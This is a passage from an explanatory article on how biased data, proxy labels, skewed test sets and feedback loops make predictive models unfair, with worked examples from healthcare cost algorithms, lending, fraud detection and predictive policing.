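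With 1,000 people in each group, half of whom show the cue in each area, officers find contraband in 155 of 550 searches in the east (28%) and 150 of 500 in the west (30%). An outcome model that uses only where people live therefore rates the west, where nine in ten people belong to B, as riskier. Without the extra searches of B, the rate would have been 30% in both areas. Rambachan and Roth explain that the direction of the effect depends on whether the additional people searched have features more typical of their own group or of the other one.

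### When a fairness correction brings the bias back

Rambachan and Roth consider models whose developers make no adjustment for fairness. Kallus and Zhou show that an adjustment can disadvantage the group that the original prejudice harmed. In their analysis, selection may depend only on recorded features, so the scores can be accurate for everyone. The disadvantage arises when a developer equalises error rates using data on the selected people.

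Suppose reliable loan applicants in two groups, A and B, have credit scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. A lender used to approve everyone in A who scored at least 60 but required at least 80 in B. A developer now wants to approve half of the reliable applicants in each group, a true positive rate of 50%, but measures that rate only among past borrowers. Half of A's reliable borrowers scored above 80 and half of B's scored above 90, so the developer sets those thresholds. Among all reliable applicants, the new rule approves 50% in A and 25% in B. A single threshold of 80 would have approved 50% in each group.

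Kallus and Zhou tested this with stop-and-frisk data too. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that in the city's whole population it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

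For these estimates, Kallus and Zhou assumed that residents showed suspicious behaviour as often as the people police had stopped from the same racial group and precinct. That is unlikely, since police stop people partly because of suspicious behaviour, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The lending example doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Which models developers build

Developers use all three designs. Li and colleagues describe two of them as common in hiring. The decision model predicts the recruiter's decision, and the zero-fill model counts applicants without an interview as unsuitable. Both inherit prejudice. Rambachan and Roth add that zero-filling is common in certain medical applications. For example, a hospital might treat everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy.

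Some hiring tools are closer to the outcome model. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies selling assessments of job applicants and found that eight built them from data on a client's past and current employees. Clients generally chose what to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stayed. Most companies publish few technical details, so it is hard to tell which design is most common.

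The two designs that inherit prejudice have the most data to learn from. In Li and colleagues' training period, a decision model or a zero-fill model could have learned from all 48,719 applicants. The outcome model had only the 2,617 whom the company interviewed, and a model of actual job performance would have had 296.

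## How labels, training and testing make a sampling problem worse

Collecting more records from an under-represented group can improve a model, but it may not help if the labels are biased. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women than in men, and it improves when records of women who had heart attacks are added. In the second, a model that uses CVs to predict who would make a good lab technician rarely picks women, and adding many more women to the data changes nothing. The labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the added ratings contain the same bias.

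Suresh and Guttag sort such problems by the stage at which they arise:

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Language software links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few of some people | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
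| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a worse stand-in for some groups than for others | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch some neighbourhoods more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One rule covers groups that need different ones | General software misreads local song lyrics in the tweets of young people in Chicago as threats |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen a gap | Shrinking a model costs it the most accuracy on rare kinds of cases |
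| Evaluation bias | The test data don't represent the people the model will be used on | Standard face collections contain few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it wasn't built to do | Judges use a prediction of reoffending to set the length of a sentence |

Selection bias is only one cause of representation bias. Even in a perfect sample of adults aged 18 to 40, pregnant people might make up only 5%, which leaves a model little data about them to learn from.

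Suppose a hospital network wants to offer extra nursing support to people who will be seriously ill next year. Group B makes up 20% of the people the network serves but 5% of its records, because many of B's members live far from a clinic. A fault in labeling, training or testing can add to the problem, and then more records alone won't help B. Or it may only hide the shortage from the people building the model.

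### Cost as a stand-in for need

The network doesn't directly record how much care people need, but it does record what their care cost. If it trains the model to predict cost, cost becomes a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. Suppose seriously ill people in A cost $5,000 a year on average and equally ill people in B cost $3,000, because people in B visit the clinic less often. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would then rank B's patients too low. This fault would remain even if the records included everyone in B, so it adds to the sampling problem.

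*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied products of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

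The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' later costs and health. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

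The two results are consistent because the hospital and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year when the number of chronic conditions was the same. Leaving race out of the algorithm did not help because it used patients' past costs, which already reflected the lower spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is an upper benchmark because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can predict perfectly.

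A better guide to what a developer could achieve comes from three new models that the researchers trained in the same way on different labels:

| Label | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
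| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three models were still reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, so someone comparing them on overall accuracy might see little reason to prefer one.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

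The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the sample, features and training method unchanged. Because the bias persisted among millions of patients and mostly disappeared with a new label, a shortage of records can't explain it.

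Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost is easy to measure, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten leading algorithms also judged them on how well they predicted it. Human judgements can be biased labels too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 2019 showing that people labelled tweets in African-American English "toxic" far more often than tweets with the same meaning in standard English. Moderation software trained on those labels then treated Black users' posts as toxic more often.

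### How unequal access distorts the records twice

All the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had insurance, but insurance doesn't guarantee care. Poorer patients may lack transport, time off work or childcare. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In the sample, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). They also made nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients.

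Barriers like these cause selection bias when they keep people out of the records, and measurement bias when people get into the records but receive too little care. Suppose each of the hospital network's two groups includes 1,000 seriously ill people. In A, 800 of them see a doctor, at an average cost of $5,000. In B, 400 do, at an average cost of $3,000. The network can correct the selection bias by giving each patient in A a weight of 1.25 and each patient in B a weight of 2.5, so that both groups count as 1,000 people. The measurement bias remains, because the weights repeat the same low bills and leave B's average cost at $3,000.

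An insurer has a record for every member, but it records the cost of care as zero for those who never see a doctor. The average cost for seriously ill people is then $4,000 in A and $1,200 in B, so B's patients look even less needy relative to A's than before. Because the insurer's sample is complete, unequal access now distorts only the label.

Replacing cost with diagnoses reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a doctor has to see patients to diagnose them. Suresh and Guttag note that diagnoses are missed more often in some groups. If that was true of Black patients in the study, counting their recorded conditions understated how ill they were, and the real gap in health was larger than the researchers measured.

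### Why training can turn a majority into a rule

Even with correct labels, a model's predictions can be more lopsided than its data. Suppose two thirds of the people in a collection of cooking pictures are women, and a model has to state whether each picture shows a man or a woman. If it can't tell from the image, its best strategy is to answer "woman" every time, which makes it right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" at random for two thirds of the pictures would reproduce the proportions in the data, but the model would be right only

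(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 56%

of the time. A training method that rewards accuracy therefore turns two thirds into all. This is bias amplification, a larger disparity in a model's output than in the data it learned from.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that software describing what people in photographs were doing exaggerated the gender imbalances in its training pictures. Men were 33% of the people cooking in those pictures, but only 16% of those the model described as cooking. The model would produce this result if it could recognise the cook's gender in about half the pictures and answered "woman" in the rest. Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where that share was above 70% in the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues reduced the average increase by about 40%, with almost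 no loss of accuracy, by forcing the predictions to stay close to the proportions in the training data.

The result is mainly of historical interest, because the models are out of date and researchers have since found faults in the measure. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined Zhao and colleagues' predictions for a second collection of pictures, labelled with the objects in them. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure counted ovens as linked with men. But men appeared in 71% of all the pictures, so ovens were actually linked with women. When the model strengthened that link, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

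The measure also did not separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labeled too many of the people near keyboards as men, even though it predicted too few keyboards in men's pictures. The remedy would be to improve the gender predictions or, as Wang and Russakovsky suggest considering, to stop making them.

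Much of the measured amplification depended on where the threshold was set. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but the true figure was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the proportions matched, average amplification for objects fell from 4 percentage points to 0.1. They did not repeat this for the activity pictures, so it is unknown whether the cooking figure would shrink in the same way.

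Researchers have proposed many other measures but have not settled on one. *DPA* (2024) reviews them and concludes that none could show both the direction of an effect and whether it was a rise or a fall when the training data were balanced. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) finds that one measure for image captions gives inconsistent scores depending on which program converts the sentences into numbers. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that another measure becomes extremely unstable on very skewed data. Amplification under ordinary training, by that paper's own measure, roughly quadrupled as the skew rose from 90% to 99%. Scores from different measures are hard to compare, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and keep the measure the same.

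### Recent evidence on amplification

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied image generators by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the settings that control how it produces a picture. Some settings strengthened the bias in the output and others weakened it. Bias amplification therefore doesn't depend only on the data and the trained model, and developers who tune these settings for speed or image quality may change the bias without noticing.

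Risk predictions show a similar effect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often an outcome occurs in two groups and is 100% when the rates are equal. The ratio fell from 48% in the COMPAS data to 37% in the predictions of a simple standard model trained on those data.

A threshold for predicting arrests can magnify a difference between groups or erase it, as the rates in ProPublica's COMPAS table illustrate. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. A model that used only race and predicted the more likely outcome would predict a new arrest for every Black defendant and for no white defendant. If the rate for Black defendants were 49%, it would predict no arrests in either group. Real models use more information, so their predictions are less extreme.

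The most direct evidence about an under-sampled group comes from software that marks school science answers. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied students who were still learning English. High-scoring answers by these students made up less than 1% of the data, so the software learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students. It tended to mark the English learners' good answers too low.

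The researchers define amplification as the gap between the groups' high-score rates in the predictions minus the gap in the human markers' scores. Write U for the share of a group's answers that the software wrongly raises to a high score and D for the share it wrongly lowers. A group's predicted high-score rate is its true rate plus U minus D, so

amplification = (U for others − U for learners) + (D for learners − D for others).

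Suppose human markers give high scores to 20% of other students and 4% of learners. The software wrongly raises 3% of other students' answers and wrongly lowers 3%, so their rate stays at 20%. It wrongly raises 0.5% of learners' answers and wrongly lowers 2.5%, so their rate falls to 2%. The gap grows by only 2 points, from 16 to 18, but the software misses 62.5% of the learners who deserved a high score (2.5 of the 4 in every 100), compared with 15% of the other students who did. When few people in a group have the outcome, the true positive rate for that group can be very low even if the amplification score is also low.

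Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by creating artificial answers that combined the content of other students' good answers with learners' ways of writing. This helped about as much as adding real answers from high-scoring learners, which suggests that a scarcity of such answers caused at least part of the bias. Neither kind of extra data would help if the human markers had penalised learners for their English, because the software would be copying biased labels.

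Other training choices can hurt small groups. Suresh and Guttag describe research on differential privacy, which stops a model from revealing details of individual training records. It also weakens the influence of under-represented cases, so accuracy on those cases falls. Shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware has a similar effect, because a model with less capacity keeps the patterns from common cases and loses more of those from rare ones. A hospital network that made either choice would need more records from B than before to serve B equally well.

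### A test drawn from the same records

Developers usually divide their records into three parts. In Suresh and Guttag's example, they use 600 of 1,000 records to train the model, 100 to choose between versions, and 300 for the final test. If 5% of the hospital network's records come from B, these parts contain about 30, 5 and 15 people from B. One extra mistake among the 15 people in the final test would raise B's measured error rate by almost 7 percentage points.

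The skewed test hides B's errors in the overall average, and it can also lead developers to choose the worse model. Compare the model from the earlier example, which made mistakes on 5% of A and 25% of B, with a rival that makes mistakes on 6% of A and 10% of B. In records where B is 5%, their overall error rates are 6.0% and 6.2%, so the developer would choose the first. Among the people the network serves, of whom B is 20%, the rates would be 9.0% and 6.8%. The developer would therefore have rejected the better model, and the choice would mostly harm B.

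The same thing can happen to an industry when many companies compete on one public test. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two common collections of test photographs. A product that failed on 35% of these women would lose only 2.6 percentage points of overall accuracy on Adience and 1.5 on IJB-A, so a company trying to climb the rankings would have had little reason to fix the problem. According to Suresh and Guttag, more balanced collections have since encouraged developers to build models that work well across groups.

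A test on a representative mix of people can still miss bias if it uses a faulty label. The usual test of the algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study would have compared predicted with actual costs, and the algorithm would have passed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, standard validation checks whether a model predicts the proxy, not whether the proxy "measures what matters".

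Testing separately by group can even make matters worse when the label is a biased proxy. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show that efforts to make a model fit such a label equally well for each group can introduce unfairness in the outcome people care about. Suppose the hospital network's features don't reveal who belongs to B. The model then predicts the same cost for every seriously ill patient in its records:

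0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $3,000 = $4,900.

The network offers support to anyone with a predicted cost above $4,000, so seriously ill people in both groups qualify. A developer compares predicted and actual costs by group, finds that the model overestimates B's costs by $1,900, and builds a separate model for each group. This makes the cost predictions more accurate, but the prediction for B falls to $3,000, so none of its seriously ill patients qualify for support.

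A second label can expose the mistake. If the developer also checked the predictions against blood tests or chronic conditions, the developer would see that B's patients were sicker than A's at the same score. That check works only if the second label isn't distorted in a similar way.

### Reporting results by group, and when it misleads

Reporting results by group exposes errors that an overall average hides. Suresh and Guttag recommend reporting several measures for finer subgroups, and choosing them with specialists and the people affected.

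But a model isn't always at fault when its results differ between groups, or fair when they are equal. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain why, first for representative data and then for selected data.

Even with representative data, the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose members face different risks. Suppose a patient's features indicate either a 5% or a 60% risk of serious illness, and these risks are correct for both groups. In group A, 10% of people are at high risk, compared with 50% in group B. The best model predicts illness only for high-risk people. It misclassifies 5% of low-risk people and 40% of high-risk people, so its error rate is 8.5% in A and 22.5% in B, the lowest possible with these features.

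Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison to help interpret such gaps. The developer reweights the whole population to match B's mix of features, then compares the model's error rate on that reweighted population with its error rate on B. In the example both are 22.5%, so the mix of risks explains the gap. When the researchers tried the method on US census data, differences in recorded features explained more of the gaps between racial groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted who had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same features were related to coverage differently in different groups.

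The controlled comparison can also hide a model's poor fit. A model might predict good health for everybody, perhaps because it saw too few high-risk patients in training. Its error rate is 10.5% in A and 32.5% in B. With B's mix of features, the whole population's error rate is also 32.5%, so the gap again appears to come from the mix. Yet a better model would cut B's error rate by 10 points and A's by only 2. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't necessarily distinguish a poor fit from a difference that would remain with the best possible model.

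Selection makes results by group harder still to interpret. As in the postal survey, records can mislead when people's chance of entering them depends on the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues express the resulting error as a ratio. For people with features x and outcome y,

true chance of y ÷ chance of y in the records = P(S = 1 | x) ÷ P(S = 1 | x, y),

where S = 1 again means that a person enters the data.

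Suppose that in both groups, A and B, 20% of people with certain features are seriously ill. In A, ill and healthy people are equally likely to enter the hospital network's records. In B, where the clinic is far away, 90% of ill people make the journey but only 30% of healthy people do. Of every 100 such people in B, the records include 18 who are ill and 24 who are healthy, so 43% of those recorded are ill. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk as 20% in A and 43% in B. If the developer tested it separately for each group on more records from the same network, both estimates would appear correct.

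This error would give B's members more support than equally ill people in A, but it could harm them if an insurer used the predictions to set prices. A health survey of randomly chosen households in the areas where B's members live could reveal the error.

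## Systems that choose their own future data

Distance from the clinic skewed the hospital network's records before anyone built a model. Once a model is in use, a feedback loop can skew the records further, because the model's decisions shape the data it later learns from. For example, a lender that rejects most applicants from group B this year will have few loans to that group to learn from next year.

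Researchers have studied these feedback loops most closely in predictive policing, where police use software to forecast where crime will happen and send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they come across, and the software learns from those records. The data therefore leave out unreported crimes on streets that nobody patrols.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two clusters of neighbourhoods with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

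Lum and Isaac gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its designers borrowed the idea from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. For each square on a map, the predicted crime rate at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's baseline rate and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. An unrecorded crime adds nothing.

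The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent extra patrols to each square. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in all three groups. The algorithm had no data on race, but it used the locations of drug crimes that police had previously recorded.

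That first run had no feedback, because the simulated patrols found no new crimes. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how fast a loop would develop in a real city. The survey estimates are also open to doubt, since people may be caught with drugs far from home. But *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, reports that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and dealing is less likely to happen near home. The second result doesn't depend on the survey. Even if police started with a representative sample of crimes, recording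 more of them in the targeted squares would make the sample unrepresentative.

### Why small differences can run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, marked with the area where the crime happened. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area marked on it. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball with the same mark. An area with 60% of the balls therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

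If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in both areas, the right split is even, but the urn does not tend towards it. If A has 60% of the balls, it gets 60% of the visits and, on average, 60% of the new balls. Its share fluctuates while the urn has few balls and settles as the urn fills up. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the numbers of balls the areas started with.

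If each area starts with one ball, A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If each starts with ten, A's share will usually end up between 29% and 71%. If A starts with 600 and B with 300, perhaps because police used to patrol A twice as heavily, A's share will usually end up within about 3 percentage points of 67%. However long the system runs, its data never reveal that the areas are equally safe. They eventually would if an officer chose the area each day by tossing a coin.

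Now suppose that a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%. If s is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.10s / (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s)).

When s is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is the right answer. But the new balls lower s, so A gets fewer visits. Once s falls to 47.6%, A's share of new balls is only 45.2%. At every value of s between 0% and 100%, A's share of new balls is smaller than s, so s keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols, whatever mix of balls the urn started with.

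The theorem describes the long run, which takes a very long time to reach when the rates are this close. If each area starts with 100 balls, the split typically reaches two to one only after B has roughly 200,000. Dropping old records speeds up the split because each new record then counts for more, and real systems do drop old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first area should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share climbed towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

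### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also hear about crimes from residents, whose calls don't depend on where officers patrol. Suppose these reports reflect the true rates too, and the system gives them a weight of w and officers' own discoveries a weight of 1 − w. If A gets a share s of the patrols, the average weight of new records each day is

A: (1 − w) × 0.10 × s + w × 0.10

B: (1 − w) × 0.11 × (1 − s) + w × 0.11.

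The split stops changing when A's share of the new records equals s. Write D for 0.01(1 − w), the weighted difference between the areas' discovery rates, and R for 0.21w, the total weight of reports. The condition then becomes

Ds² − (D + R)s + 0.10w = 0,

and the solution that the urn settles on is

s = [D + R − √((D + R)² − 0.4wD)] / 2D.

With equal weights, w is 0.5, D is 0.005 and R is 0.105, so

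s = [0.11 − √(0.0121 − 0.001)] / 0.01 = 46.4%.

The table gives the result for other weights.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Reports therefore weaken the feedback loop, and with half the weight they nearly cancel it. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more. If the rates were 10% and 20%, A would have a third of the crime but get 27% of the patrols, even with equal weights. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback matters least when crime rates are similar, which is also when forecasts are least useful.

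This result assumes that people in both areas are equally willing to call the police, but Lum and Isaac note that willingness varies with trust. If residents of A reported crimes at half the rate assumed above, A would get about 30% of the patrols instead of 46%, mainly because the reports would understate its share of crime.

### Correcting what the software sees

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the officers' discoveries before the software learns from them. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With the original rates, the chance that a day adds a ball for A is then

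s × 0.10 × (1 − s),

and the chance that it adds one for B is

(1 − s) × 0.11 × s.

Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 no matter how the police divide their time. The method is related to inverse-probability weighting, but it discards records from heavily patrolled areas instead of giving them less weight. Residents' reports don't need this correction because patrols don't affect them.

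The researchers tested the remedy with Oakland's records, which contained 609 past incidents for the busiest area and 7 for one chosen at random. Estimated drug use implied that the busiest area should get 61% of the patrols. The ordinary urn model sent nearly all of them there, while the corrected model moved towards 61%. The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm without any change to the software. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones still fluctuated, but around the right split.

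Like weighting, the filter can't help an area that gets no patrols. It also relies on officers finding crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose crime is equally common in areas A and B, but officers search more people in B, so they find an offence on 15% of visits there, compared with 10% in A. The corrected system would send 60% of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime doesn't follow true crime.

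### Five kinds of loop

In policing, the loop arises because decisions affect which crimes get recorded, but decisions can affect later data in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of loop by what the decision changes, and uses Suresh and Guttag's terms for the biases.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
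|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | Representation bias |
| Model | Whose outcomes enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people it approved | Representation bias |
| Individual | What people are really like | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | Historical bias |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement bias |
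| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A lender charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them likelier to default | Measurement bias |

One system can have several loops at once, and lending can have all five.

A loop can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a video to two groups of users who are equally interested in it. At the start, the site's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the site updated its records with what people clicked on, the understatement almost disappeared. This feature loop helped because the new information was accurate. An arrest record that reflects how closely police watch someone would not have the same effect.

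Their other simulations were worse for the second group, whose members were now less interested in the video on average. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left the site, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The second group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In the model loop, the site learned only from people who saw the recommendation. Its errors about the first group soon vanished, but those about the second lasted much longer. They eventually faded because noise in the records sometimes led the site to recommend the video to people it would otherwise have passed over, so it accidentally collected data on them.

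People may also change their behaviour in response to a system. A student can study harder to meet a college's admission rule, or only practise for the test. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of inspections in which violations increase at sites that inspectors ignore and decrease at sites they visit. Ensign and colleagues' urn model omits deterrence. Patrols that deter crime would counteract the runaway feedback in that model, because officers would find less crime in the places they visited most.

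### A bank that learns from its own suspicions

When a bank blocks an account application because it looks fraudulent, the bank never learns whether the application was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes it as common practice to record blocked applications as fraud and train the next model on them.

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 60 of these and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones. The bank later discovers the 40 frauds it missed. Its records count everyone it blocked as a fraud, so they now list 595 frauds, 83% of whom are honest people. If the next model blocks everyone who resembles those 595, as well as 5% of the applicants recorded as honest, it will block about 9.7% of honest applicants, but the bank will believe the figure is still 5%.

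Pombal and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 500,000 applications that a large bank received over eight months. They trained a model, added the applications it flagged to the data as frauds, moved forward a month and retrained, for four rounds in all. Each time, they set the threshold so that the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants flagged, would appear to be 5%. For older applicants, the real rate rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and the gap between older and younger applicants widened.

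The researchers also tried setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalise the recorded false positive rates. The real rates still tended to drift apart because the records used to set the thresholds were wrong. Dropping old data brought the recorded and real rates closer together but seemed to widen the gap between the age groups.

This is stronger evidence than a purely artificial simulation because the applicants were real. But the researchers replayed the retraining on stored data, so they did not observe the loop at an actual bank. A bank that investigated some blocked applications, or heard from angry customers, might notice the problem sooner.

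Using some checks to gather data can interrupt such a loop, as when a lender approves a few applicants at random. Weerts and colleagues compared random checks with checks on the transactions whose predictions were least certain, using a simulated fraud detection system that retrained every day for 25 days. Men and women committed fraud equally often, but the initial training data showed different rates. In the preliminary results, checking the uncertain cases reduced the harm from the skewed data more than random checks did. Predictions tend to be less certain for a group with few transactions in the training data, so this method can direct more checks to that group without information about who belongs to it.

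Most remedies for bias have not been tested under repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds, in simulation or with live users. Of these, 22 concerned recommender systems, such as those for films and music, and more than half measured only performance, not fairness. Lenders and police forces therefore have very little evidence about which remedies work over time.

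### People who absorb a model's bias

A feedback loop can also pass through the people who label the data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified sets as more sad 65% of the time.

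Glickman and Sharot confirmed in two further tests that the model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When they trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. Software that guessed the gender of people in cooking pictures amplified bias in the same way.

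New participants then did the task with the model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed, compared with 4% when people in a separate experiment reconsidered on their own. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set of faces, also shifted. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials with it.

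When people replaced the model in the same chain, the bias did not increase. When participants worked with the model but believed it was a person, their bias grew, though less than when they knew it was an AI. So the effect came partly from the model's stronger bias and partly from how people regarded the model. An accurate model improved people's judgements.

Nobody retrained the model on the second group's answers, so the experiment covered only one pass around the loop. A half-second judgement about faces also differs greatly from a doctor's diagnosis or a recruiter's rating, where people have more time and more reason to disagree. Still, the result is a warning for organisations that rely on human reviewers to correct a model. If reviewers gradually adopt the model's errors, their corrections and any labels they provide for the next version will become less useful.

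### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence on policing outside simulation comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas to patrol when they had time. Random assignment determined whether PredPol's method or a human crime analyst chose the areas, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

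In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The percentages below are shares of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people in each division.

| Division | Black, analyst's map | Black, algorithm's map | Latino, analyst's map | Latino, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
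| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

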